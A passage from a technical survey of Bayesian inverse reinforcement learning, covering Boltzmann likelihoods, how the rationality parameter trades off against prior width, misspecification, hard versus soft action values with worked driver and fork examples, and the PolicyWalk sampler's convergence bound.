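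The unnormalised likelihood distorts the differences between rewards, which matter for planning, as well as their overall level, which does not. Take the agent at the fork who went left four times and right once, with independent Gaussian priors of variance 1 on the two rewards $x$ and $y$. The unnormalised likelihood is $e^{4x+y}$, so the posteriors for $x$ and $y$ are Gaussian with means 4 and 1. Their difference has a mean of 3, compared with 0.99 under the correct likelihood, and its standard deviation remains at the prior value of 1.41. After 80 left turns and 20 right turns, the posterior from the unnormalised likelihood has a mean difference of 60, while the correct one peaks at about 1.34, close to $\log 4$.

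Dividing by the sum over actions in each state solves the problem, because adding $c$ to every reward then multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Choi and Kim write the likelihood this way, as do most later papers, usually without comment. It is unclear which version Ramachandran and Amir implemented. Their estimates were close to the true rewards, which would be surprising if the sampler had used the printed formula with a large $\beta$.

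They also drop the normaliser in their proof that the sampler converges quickly, but the omission matters less there. The proof requires the log posterior density to be nearly concave, which they derive from bounds on the size of the action values. With $k$ actions, those bounds also keep the normalised log-probability of each choice within $2\beta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of $-\log k$, so a similar argument works with different constants.

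### Scoring a critic in place of a reward

Computing $Q^*$ exactly for each candidate reward is expensive, so some methods replace it with a critic, a separately trained function $Q_\theta$ that estimates action values. The likelihood term becomes

$$\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q_\theta(s_i,b))}$$

When the likelihood is computed from a critic's action values, the reward no longer appears in it. For a fixed critic, every reward then has the same likelihood, and Bayes' rule would return the prior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that this likelihood term alone amounts to copying the demonstrator's actions. In their method, AVRIL, the demonstrations influence the reward through a separate term that ties it to the critic, so what the learner infers about the reward depends on how well that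 term works.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls the corresponding model of behaviour a "generalized Boltzmann policy" with respect to the critic. The name is accurate because the model describes an agent that uses the critic's values to choose its actions. If the critic's value for one of two actions is 0.5 too high and $\beta = 5$, the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ for every recorded choice.

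Economists have a pseudo-likelihood in which this kind of error vanishes. Rust's original method for dynamic discrete choice solves the whole planning problem for each candidate set of reward parameters. *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) avoids this by starting from a rough estimate $\hat\pi$ of the choice probabilities, such as smoothed frequencies in the data. For any candidate reward, the method computes what each action would be worth if the agent followed $\hat\pi$ from the next step on, which requires only linear equations. A softmax turns these values into predicted choice probabilities, and the method selects the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. The predictions for that reward can then be used as a better $\hat\pi$ for another round.

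Here the method plugs in a policy, $\hat\pi$, and recalculates its value for every candidate reward, so the expression still scores the reward. Errors in $\hat\pi$ do little harm because the derivative of the predictions with respect to $\hat\pi$ is zero when $\hat\pi$ equals the optimal choice probabilities for the candidate reward, as Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999) prove in the working-paper version.

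Small errors in $\hat\pi$ have little effect on the computed value because the optimal choice probabilities maximise the agent's value, and a function is flat at its maximum. For two actions with soft values of 2 and 1, an error of five percentage points in $\hat\pi$ lowers the computed value of the state by only 0.007. Doubling the error makes the loss about four times as large, 0.028. The argument depends on the entropy bonus (or the economists' equivalent, random shocks to preferences). Without it, the optimal policy is deterministic, and a small probability of taking the worse action lowers the value in direct proportion.

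So if $\hat\pi$ converges to the true choice probabilities as the data grow, the estimated reward has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the rounds of updating converge, they converge to the maximum-likelihood estimate itself. In simulations of a bus company deciding when to replace engines, one round gave poor estimates, but two rounds came very close to maximum likelihood, even when Aguirregabiria and Mira started from random numbers instead of estimated probabilities. On the same problem, the full procedure was 7 to 19 times faster than Rust's.

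A neural critic trained alongside the reward has no such guarantee. It may not equal the value of any policy under that reward, and its errors are multiplied by $\beta$ and directly affect the odds.

### The scale of the reward and the width of the prior

Choices identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward's scale, so Pitis calls any claim about the right value of $\beta$ "vacuous" until someone fixes that scale.

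In a Bayesian model, the prior fixes it. Suppose each reward has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $R = \sigma u$, where $u$ has a standard deviation of 1. Action values scale with the reward, so

$$\beta Q^*(s,a;R) = \beta\sigma\, Q^*(s,a;u)$$

The predicted behaviour depends on $\beta$ and the prior's width $\sigma$ only through their product, so a model with $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$ makes the same predictions as one with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$. Readers therefore need both values to tell how rational the demonstrator is assumed to be.

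This can greatly change the conclusions when data are scarce. For the agent who went left at the fork all five times, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$ gave a MAP difference of 1.63, which implies a 16% chance of going right next time. If either $\beta$ or $\sigma$ is 10 instead, the chance is about 0.5%.

The trade-off also undermines a remark in the 2007 convergence proof, which assumes that $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir say this is not really a restriction, because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the assumed demonstrator almost random. With 1,000 states, $R_{\max} = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the best action can be at most 2% more likely than the worst, so the demonstrations contain almost no information. Raising $\beta$ restores the information,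 but then the bound on the sampling time grows exponentially with $N$.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong $\beta$. They created gridworld demonstrators with four values of $\beta$, from random to optimal behaviour, and ran their method on each demonstrator with each value. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. This may be because lowering $\beta$ is equivalent to narrowing the prior, which keeps the learner from overinterpreting a few choices. At the fork with four left turns and one right turn, halving $\beta$ lowers the MAP prediction for going left from 71% to 61%. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring $\beta$ from the demonstrations to future work.

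### Inferring rationality and reward together

Learning $\beta$ from data is a small case of a larger problem, which is to find out both what people want and how they fall short of getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ together with a planner $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The likelihood of a policy is then

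$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no definite value until someone supplies a prior over planners. The Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$ supplies one by giving a single planner all of the probability.

If planners are unrestricted, behaviour provides no information about the reward, because for any policy there is a planner that maps every reward to it. Whatever the learner then does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

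A natural remedy is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they find three explanations that are always about as short as possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what they in fact do, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
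- The person gets a penalty of 1 for doing what they in fact do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of these degenerate explanations adds only a few instructions to that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that an explanation people would accept is longer, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If so, a learner that prefers short programs would prefer a degenerate explanation.

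Their other result is harder to avoid. Given any explanation of a person's behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have a new planner reverse it again before planning. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and its program is barely longer, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they pursue. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. But any ordinary language can express a double negation in very little code.

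Watching the person in more environments can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but it cannot separate the person's reward from their rationality. The learner has to assume something about rationality that it cannot observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they infer that people share many such assumptions because people often agree about what others want. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is a normative assumption that rules out the reversed reward by assuming that the demonstrator does better than chance on its own reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis could put a prior on $\beta$ and learn it because they considered only Boltzmann planners with positive $\beta$.

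### Which errors in the model do harm

Some mistakes about the demonstrator matter much less than others. Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's full policy, which gives every action nonzero probability, and fits a Boltzmann model to it. The fitted action values rank the actions in each state by how often the demonstrator takes them. The fitted reward therefore has the right optimal policy in that environment whenever the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one. This holds for the demonstrator who presses the wrong button 5% of the time, although the learner misjudges how bad the error is.

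*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of misspecification in this sense. A model that assumes perfect optimality is robust to none, and the maximum causal entropy model is in between. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that a wrong $\beta$ does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward. With limited data, $\beta$ also determines how strongly the prior influences the inferred reward, so the result does not conflict with the experiment of Bajgar and colleagues.

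None of the standard models is robust to a wrong transition law or discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this analysis by giving exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How a posterior can be narrow and wrong

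Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of $y$ two steps later. The true $y$ is 2, but the person is impatient, with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the later reward is worth $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ to them. With $\beta = 1$, they take the immediate reward 62% of the time. The learner is given $\beta$ and the immediate reward but assumes $\gamma = 0.9$. It correctly infers a gap of 0.5 between the action values, then solves $1 - 0.81y = 0.5$ and gets $y \approx 0.62$.

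After 1,000 choices, with a broad prior, the posterior for $y$ has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the true value is 17 standard deviations away. If the learner later has to choose between the two rewards when both are available immediately, it will confidently take the smaller one. Checking the model's fit to the data would not reveal the error, because the model predicts the observed 62% exactly.

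A posterior measures uncertainty assuming that the model is right. As data accumulate, it concentrates on the rewards whose predicted choice frequencies come closest to the real ones. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, whether or not any of those rewards is correct. The Bayesian method represents the ambiguity among rewards well, but it leaves out any doubt about the demonstrator that the learner did not include in the model.

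One response is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for people's preferences between pairs of language model outputs. Instead of fixing $\beta$, it lowers $\beta$ for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely to distort the judgement. According to the paper, the same idea could apply to demonstrations. The method requires some way of telling which choices are unreliable, and it cannot correct a bias that makes people prefer the worse option, because even $\beta = 0$ only discards the choice.

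Another option is tempering, which raises the whole likelihood to a power below 1 so that the learner counts, say, 1,000 choices as 100. This differs from lowering $\beta$. At the fork with four left turns and one right turn, halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum-likelihood gap from 1.39 to 2.77, because a less rational agent needs a larger gap to behave the same way. Tempering leaves the gap at 1.39 and widens the distribution around it. This is a reasonable correction for choices that are not independent, like the driver's fifty detours, but it does not move the centre of the posterior. In the impatient-person example, counting 1,000 choices as 100 raises the standard deviation to 0.25, and the true reward is still more than five standard deviations away.

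A prior on the person's discount factor addresses the actual mistake. Any pair $(\gamma, y)$ with $y = 0.5/\gamma^2$ fits the choices equally well, from $y = 0.62$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ to $y = 2$ at $\gamma = 0.5$. The posterior therefore stays wide, however many of these choices the learner sees, until the learner also sees the person choose between rewards with a different delay.

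## How a point estimate brings the Bayesian method close to maximum entropy

A learner that reports only the most probable reward can ignore $P(D)$, which is the same for every reward. With the Boltzmann likelihood, it maximises

$$\sum_i \Big( \beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R) - \log \sum_b \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s_i,b;R)\big) \Big) + \log P(R)$$

The sum measures how well the reward fits the demonstrations, and the last term penalises rewards with low prior probability. MaxEnt IRL maximises the same expression as this Bayesian point estimate, except that it replaces the "hard" action values $Q^*$ with soft ones and has no prior term.

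### Priors as penalties

In the log posterior, a Gaussian prior centred on zero becomes a squared penalty on the rewards, and a Laplacian prior becomes a penalty on their absolute values. A uniform prior adds only a constant, so the MAP estimate equals the maximum-likelihood estimate unless the latter lies outside the range the prior permits.

MaxEnt IRL often has a penalty too. If the learner matches the feature counts only to within $\varepsilon$, the dual problem gains the term $\varepsilon \sum_j |\theta_j|$. A feature whose counts already match to within $\varepsilon$ then gets a weight of zero, and the counts of any feature with a nonzero weight are off by exactly $\varepsilon$. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this is a MAP problem. They trained their taxi model with exponentiated gradient descent, which has a similar effect on the weights, so even the original MaxEnt IRL mildly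 favored some rewards over others.

With $m$ demonstrations, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a Laplacian prior on each weight $\theta_j$, proportional to $\exp(-m\varepsilon|\theta_j|)$. A fixed prior therefore implies a tolerance that shrinks like $1/m$, whereas the sampling error in the feature counts shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$. If the learner matches its tolerance to the sampling error, as seems natural, the implied prior narrows with every demonstration, which is hard to interpret as a belief held before seeing any data.

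A Gaussian prior also breaks the exact match. For the soft likelihood without discounting, the MAP weights satisfy

$$\hat f - F(\pi_\theta) = \frac{\theta}{m\sigma^2}$$

At the fork, for example, the demonstrator went left 80% of the time, while the MAP model goes left 71% of the time. The prior therefore makes the weights more stable but weakens MaxEnt IRL's guarantee of matching the demonstrator's return.

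### The 2011 theorem

To get from the MAP objective to causal MaxEnt IRL, we use a uniform prior, replace $Q^*$ with the soft action value and weight the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which the usual Bayesian likelihood does not do. For a general $\beta$, the value of a state in the soft Bellman equations is

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\big(\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)\big)$$

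MaxEnt IRL normally fixes $\beta$ at 1, as does *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. This is harmless under an unbounded uniform prior, but under a Gaussian prior it is a real assumption about the demonstrator.

Choi and Kim proved the correspondence in 2011 as part of a theorem covering five algorithms, each with its own $f$ in the generalised likelihood $\exp(\beta f(D;R))$:

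| Algorithm | What $f$ measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | Log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy distribution | Uniform |
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's estimated return minus the best possible return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, or a penalty on its square | Gaussian |
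| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | Lead of the optimal policy over the demonstrator, on the feature where that lead is smallest | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared error in predicting the demonstrator's action frequencies | Uniform |

For MaxEnt IRL the proof is immediate, because the method already maximises a likelihood. The theorem covers the 2008 version, but the same argument applies to the causal version.

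The correspondence is stronger for MaxEnt IRL than for the other four methods because its $f$ is already the logarithm of a probability. With $\beta = 1$ and a proper prior, Bayes' rule therefore gives a genuine posterior. The other methods use scores, which would need a reward-dependent normaliser to become probabilities of the data, and the original algorithms have no such term.

### Where hard and soft values part

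At the last step of an episode, both kinds of action value equal the immediate reward, so the two likelihoods are identical for one-step choices like the fork. They also agree over many steps if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because future rewards then add the same amount to every action's value, and that amount cancels.

They part when some actions lead to more options than others. Suppose a driver can take road A, which ends the trip with reward $r$, or road B, which leads to a second junction where each of three roads ends the trip with reward $r$. Let $\gamma = \beta = 1$. The hard value of B is the best reward available after it, $r$, so the driver takes B with probability 1/2. The soft value of B is $\log(3e^r) = r + \log 3$, so the probability is

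$$\frac{3e^r}{e^r + 3e^r} = \frac34$$

With soft values, each of the four complete routes has probability 1/4. With hard values, A has probability 1/2 and the three routes through B have 1/6 each.

Now suppose we see the driver take A half of the time. A learner using hard values concludes that all the routes are equally good. A learner using soft values expects the driver to favor B because of its three roads, so it infers that A's reward is higher by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

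We can state the difference in general. Suppose both learners know the demonstrator's full policy $\pi$, with $\beta = 1$ and no restriction on the reward, and give each state the same value $v(s)$. The soft equations give

$$R_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma E[v(s')]$$

With hard values, $v(s)$ is the value of the best action, which the demonstrator takes with the highest probability, $\pi_{\max}(s)$. The value of any action is then $v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\max}(s)$, and so

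$$R_{\text{hard}}(s,a) = R_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \log \pi_{\max}(s)$$

Apart from potential shaping, the hard model therefore adds a reward for being in states where the demonstrator is unpredictable. In the soft model, the entropy bonus already makes those states attractive. At the junction after B, the driver takes each road a third of the time and the extra reward is $\log 3$. If the demonstrator takes its favourite action 90% of the time, the extra reward is 0.11 per step. For a demonstrator that is nearly deterministic everywhere, the two models give nearly the same reward.

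### How large the gap can get

With $|A|$ actions, the log-sum-exp always lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\log|A|/\beta$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which a soft action value exceeds the corresponding hard one. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the whole excess comes from the discounted value of the next state. That value is too high by at most $\Delta$ from later steps plus $\log|A|/\beta$ from the log-sum-exp itself:

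$$\Delta \le \gamma\Big(\Delta + \frac{\log|A|}{\beta}\Big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma \log|A|}{\beta(1-\gamma)}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the bound shrinks to zero, consistent with Rawat and Rust's remark that soft values converge to hard ones in this limit. But the bound can be very loose. Choi and Kim's gridworlds have four moves and a discount factor of 0.99, so with $\beta = 1$ the bound is 137. If no reward exceeds 1, the largest possible return is only 100.

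A large gap is not necessarily a problem. If every reward is zero, the gap reaches the bound, and yet both models predict that the agent picks actions uniformly at random. Behaviour depends only on how much the gap differs between the actions in a state. The difference in log-odds between the two models is therefore at most

$$\beta\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

Because $\beta$ cancels here, the difference in log-odds need not shrink as $\beta$ grows. In the driver's case, the soft value of B exceeds the hard one by $\log 3/\beta$. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.001, but the log-odds multiply it by 1,000, so hard values still give B a probability of 1/2 and soft values still give it 3/4.

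A high $\beta$ brings the predictions close together when one road is clearly better. If every route through B has a reward 0.1 lower than A's and $\beta = 100$, both models predict that the driver will almost always take A. The probability of taking B is 0.005% under hard values and 0.014% under soft ones. The odds still differ by a factor of three, but this matters only if the driver takes B.

Each additional two-way junction also doubles the number of routes. If B led through ten such junctions in a row, with equally good roads at each, it would offer 1,024 routes, and with soft values the driver would take A about 0.1% of the time.

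### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues consider the branching effect a reason to reject hard values. Their example has three equally good routes between two places. The hard model gives one route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the first route splits off before the other two separate. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a third. For the return trip, the hard model's probabilities change, although the roads are the same.

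They call this label bias, a term from the literature on models for labelling sequences. The model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction, not with routes that branched off earlier, so the best route may not be the most probable one. Suppose three routes go through B, and each has a reward 0.5 higher than A. With hard values, A has a probability of 38% and each of the better routes 21%. With soft values, A has 17% and each of the others 28%.

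Whether this is a defect depends on why the driver's choices vary. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, mention two possibilities, that people act on information the observer lacks and that their decisions are intrinsically random. If the driver will see the traffic on arriving at the second junction, having three roads to choose from is an advantage. In the economists' version of the model, with Gumbel shocks, this advantage is worth exactly $\log 3$ on average. If the driver's choices vary only by mistake, three equally good roads are no better than one, and hard values describe the first choice correctly. Rawat and Rust interpret the hard model as a model of optimisation error.

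Still, the agent in the hard model is rather odd, because it makes mistakes now but plans as though it will never make another. Rawat and Rust call the soft equation "internally consistent" by comparison. But for an agent that makes mistakes, soft values move in the wrong direction. Suppose the second junction has just two roads, worth 1 and −1, and $\beta = 1$. The driver takes the worse road 12% of the time, which lowers the true value of arriving at the junction to 0.76. The hard value is still 1, and the soft value rises to 1.13. Chan and van der Schaar write the likelihood with the value of the demonstrator's own policy, which would be 0.76 here. That is the consistent way to model mistakes, but most Bayesian papers, including the 2026 one by Bajgar and colleagues, use $Q^*$.

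The taxi data support soft values. The average log-probability of a real route was −6.85 under MaxEnt IRL and −7.91 under the hard model, so MaxEnt IRL makes a typical route about 2.9 times as probable. Taxi drivers plausibly respond to things the data don't contain. However, the comparison may overstate MaxEnt IRL's advantage, because Ziebart and colleagues trained it on a limited class of reasonably good routes, and a model that spreads its probability over fewer routes gives each one a higher probability.

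A learner that assumes the wrong model of the driver can get the preferred road wrong, even with unlimited data. Suppose road A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and the driver follows the soft model. The driver then takes B 65% of the time, and a learner using hard values infers that B's reward is 0.6 higher. If instead B's reward is 0.5 higher and the driver follows the hard model, the driver takes B 62% of the time, and a learner using soft values infers that A's reward is 0.6 higher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that a learner using the maximum causal entropy model is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly if only the weight on the entropy bonus is wrong, but not if the model has any other error. The result for the Boltzmann model is similar.

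Closing two of the three roads after B would show which model fits the driver. If the routes are equally good, the soft model predicts that B's share will fall from 75% to 50%, and the hard model predicts no change.

### The 2011 gridworlds

Choi and Kim tested MaxEnt IRL alongside MAP estimates with hard values, using the gridworlds described earlier. They also ran a version of MaxEnt IRL with the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights. By their own theorem, ordinary MaxEnt IRL is the version with a uniform prior, so the results allow us to vary the prior and the likelihood separately. The table gives the value loss:

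| Grid and number of weights | Hard, uniform prior | MaxEnt, uniform prior | Hard, Gaussian prior | MaxEnt, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 24×24, 144 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 24×24, 576 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 32×32, 64 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 32×32, 256 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| 32×32, 1,024 | 2.17 | 2.91 | 0.87 | 1.88 |

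Under the Gaussian prior, the two likelihoods performed almost equally well in the first four rows. On the larger grid with 256 or 1,024 weights, hard values did much better than soft values. Adding the prior to MaxEnt IRL lowered its value loss in every row, by 27% to 55%. So for problems of moderate size, the choice of prior mattered more than the choice between hard and soft values.

The gap in the last two rows may exist because the Gaussian prior keeps the rewards small. With small rewards, a maximum entropy agent moves almost at random, which averages out the differences between individual cells. The hard model assumes that the agent will exploit those differences from the next step on, so it can explain purposeful behaviour with smaller weights. With only ten data sets, the gap may also be partly noise.

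The prior seems to have an even larger effect on the weights. With 36 weights, it cut MaxEnt IRL's weight error from 6.05 to 0.83, and in the other rows by a factor of 8 to 10. I think most of this improvement is shrinkage towards zero. If the variance of the true weights was 0.1, as stated, guessing zero for all 1,024 weights would produce an error of about 10. MaxEnt IRL with the prior had an error of 3.13, even though the demonstrations contain only 500 steps and so leave at least 524 of the 1,024 cells unvisited. Guessing zero for those cells alone would produce an error of about 7.

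The numbers make more sense if 0.1 was the standard deviation. Guessing zero would then produce errors of 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 in the six rows. MaxEnt IRL with the prior had errors of 0.83, 1.22, 2.33, 0.76, 1.53 and 3.13. Maximum margin planning had similar weight errors, from 0.83 to 3.17, but its policies performed poorly, with value losses between 8.9 and 16.3.

The experiment is a poor test of hard against soft values for two other reasons. First, the agent's moves are partly random, and Choi and Kim cite only the 2008 version of MaxEnt IRL, which handles random transitions approximately. If they used that version, its losses partly reflect the approximation. Second, the demonstrator was optimal, so its behaviour contained none of the variation that the two models explain differently.

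The choice of optimiser could affect the result far more than the choice of likelihood. Choi and Kim ran policy matching with two gradient methods that maximise the same objective. On the 24×24 grid with 144 weights, the value loss was 0.67 with the plain gradient and 8.97 with the natural gradient.

MaxEnt IRL is a convex problem, an advantage the table does not show. A Gaussian prior preserves this convexity and makes the MAP estimate unique, even when many rewards fit equally well. With hard values, the maximum-likelihood and MAP problems are not convex, so two people who start the search from different rewards may report different MAP estimates from the same data. *Human Behavior Modeling*, by Ziebart and colleagues, criticizes the hard model mainly for this non-convexity and for the learned model's lack of a performance guarantee.

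### Keeping a posterior under the soft likelihood

A unique estimate can look better supported than it is. Suppose the driver takes A half of the time and divides the trips through B equally among the three roads that follow. A learner using soft values gives each of the four final roads its own reward, with a broad Gaussian prior centred on zero. After many trips, the MAP estimate is close to 0.82 for A and −0.27 for each of the others. The difference of 1.10 comes from the data, but the level comes entirely from the prior, which favours the rewards with the smallest sum of squares. If the learner instead gave the three roads after B one shared reward, the estimate would be 0.55 and −0.55. A reader can't tell from either pair of numbers alone which part the driver's choices support.

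A posterior would show this, and it does not require hard values. Bayes' rule works equally well with the soft likelihood, and both economists and machine learning researchers have combined the two. Rawat and Rust credit two 2009 papers, one by Imai and colleagues and one by Norets, with introducing Bayesian inference by MCMC for dynamic discrete choice models. Because these methods can simulate the unobserved shocks, they can drop the assumptions that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time.

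*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2011 method by Levine and colleagues that combines the maximum entropy likelihood with a Gaussian process prior. Under this prior, situations with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The reward can be a nonlinear function of the features, but the method needs several approximations.

Bayesian IRL requires a prior that integrates to one, but MaxEnt IRL does not, because it only computes a maximum.

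The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty to the MAP estimate. Suppose the driver takes A in five of ten recorded choices, and the three roads after B share one reward. A's reward and this shared reward have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the soft likelihood, the MAP estimate of A's reward is 0.91 higher than that of the shared reward. The posterior standard deviation of the difference is about 0.6, and the probability that A's reward is higher is 93%. Under the hard likelihood, the MAP difference is zero and the probability is 50%.

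A learner that doesn't know which model describes the driver can put a prior on the models as well. If each starts at 50%, then after the ten choices the hard model has a probability of 56% and the soft one 44%, and the overall probability that A pays more is 69%. Further trips that divide evenly do little to distinguish the models, because both fit an even split perfectly. The odds settle at about 1.35 to 1 in favour of the hard model, only because it fits an even split with no difference in reward, which is slightly more plausible under the prior.

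## Computing the posterior approximately

At the fork, behaviour depended on a single difference between two rewards, so a short numerical integration gave the whole posterior. When every state has its own reward, Bayes' rule requires an integral over all of the rewards at once:

$$P(D) = \int P(D \mid R)\,P(R)\,dR$$

Replacing the integral with a sum over a grid of reward values doesn't help. If each of the 25 states of a 5×5 gridworld can have one of ten reward values, there are $10^{25}$ candidate reward functions, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 300 billion years.

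Each check also takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood depends on the optimal action values, and finding these requires solving a planning problem. One sweep of the Bellman equation through all the states multiplies the error by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes nearly 700 sweeps to make the error a thousand times smaller. In problems where only a neural network can represent the action values, planning means training the network, which can take hours. Chan and van der Schaar call it "completely untenable" to do this thousands of times.

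Sampling avoids the integral. A thousand independent draws from the posterior give the mean of any one reward with a standard error of about 3% of its posterior standard deviation, however many other rewards there are. The usual way to draw from the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the space of reward functions and spends more time where the posterior is higher. Each step uses only the ratio of the posterior densities of two reward functions, so $P(D)$ cancels, but computing that ratio still requires solving the planning problem.

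### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir designed their sampler, PolicyWalk, to plan as rarely as possible. It moves over a grid of reward vectors with spacing $\delta$. It starts at a random vector $R$ and finds an optimal policy $\pi$ by policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring vector $R'$ at random, which differs from $R$ by $\delta$ in one state.
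2. Compute the action values of the current policy $\pi$ under $R'$.
3. If some action now beats the one that $\pi$ takes, run policy iteration again, starting from $\pi$. Otherwise $\pi$ is still optimal, and step 2 has already produced the optimal action values.
4. Move to $R'$ with probability $\min\big(1, P(R' \mid D)/P(R \mid D)\big)$. Otherwise stay at $R$ and count it again.

The second step takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Changing one state's reward by $\delta$ changes the values by $\delta$ times one column of the matrix $(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}$, which the sampler can store. When the optimal policy does change, it usually changes in only a few states, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to update it.

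The agent who went left four times and right once again serves as the example, with independent Gaussian priors of variance 1 and $\beta = 1$. If the chain is at $x = y = 0$ and $\delta = 0.5$, raising $x$ to 0.5 multiplies the posterior density by 1.60, so the chain always accepts this move. Lowering $x$ to −0.5 multiplies the density by 0.36, so the chain accepts it 36% of the time. In general, if one reward is twice as probable as its neighbour, the chain is half as likely to accept a move to the neighbour as a move back, so in the long run it spends twice as much time at the more probable reward.

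This scheme explores slowly because its steps are small. A random walk needs about $k^2$ moves to travel $k$ grid points. With $\delta = 0.1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, crossing the range takes about 400 moves per state, or 57,600 steps in a problem with 144 states, even if the chain accepts every proposal. Consecutive samples are nearly identical, so a long run may contain little independent information.

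### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly, which is rarely proved for MCMC methods. Rapid mixing means that the number of steps needed to approach the posterior grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With $N$ states, a uniform prior over $[-R_{\max}, R_{\max}]$ and $R_{\max}$ of order $1/N$, the chain gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps.

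The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Applegate and Kannan about densities whose logarithm is nearly concave. A concave log density has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck. Let $\kappa$ be the furthest that the log density dips below a straight line between two of its points, and let $\ell$ be a bound on its slope. The number of steps is then at most of order

$$N^2 R_{\max}^2\, \ell^2\, e^{2\kappa} \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

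Ramachandran and Amir's log density is $\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)$, without the normaliser. It is convex in the reward, so it bends the wrong way, but it cannot bend far. All action values lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with $n$ recorded choices

$$\kappa \le \frac{2\beta n R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof uses $N$ for both the number of recorded choices and the number of states. With $n = N$ and $R_{\max} = c/N$, the bound on $\kappa$ becomes $2\beta c/(1-\gamma)$, which does not depend on $N$. The slope is of order $N$, and the remaining powers of $N$ multiply to $N^2$.

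The bound that makes the chain fast also limits what it can learn. The log-likelihood lies in an interval of length $2\beta n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the demonstrations can change the relative density of any two rewards by at most the factor

$$F = \exp\Big(\frac{2\beta n R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big) = \exp\Big(\frac{2\beta c}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

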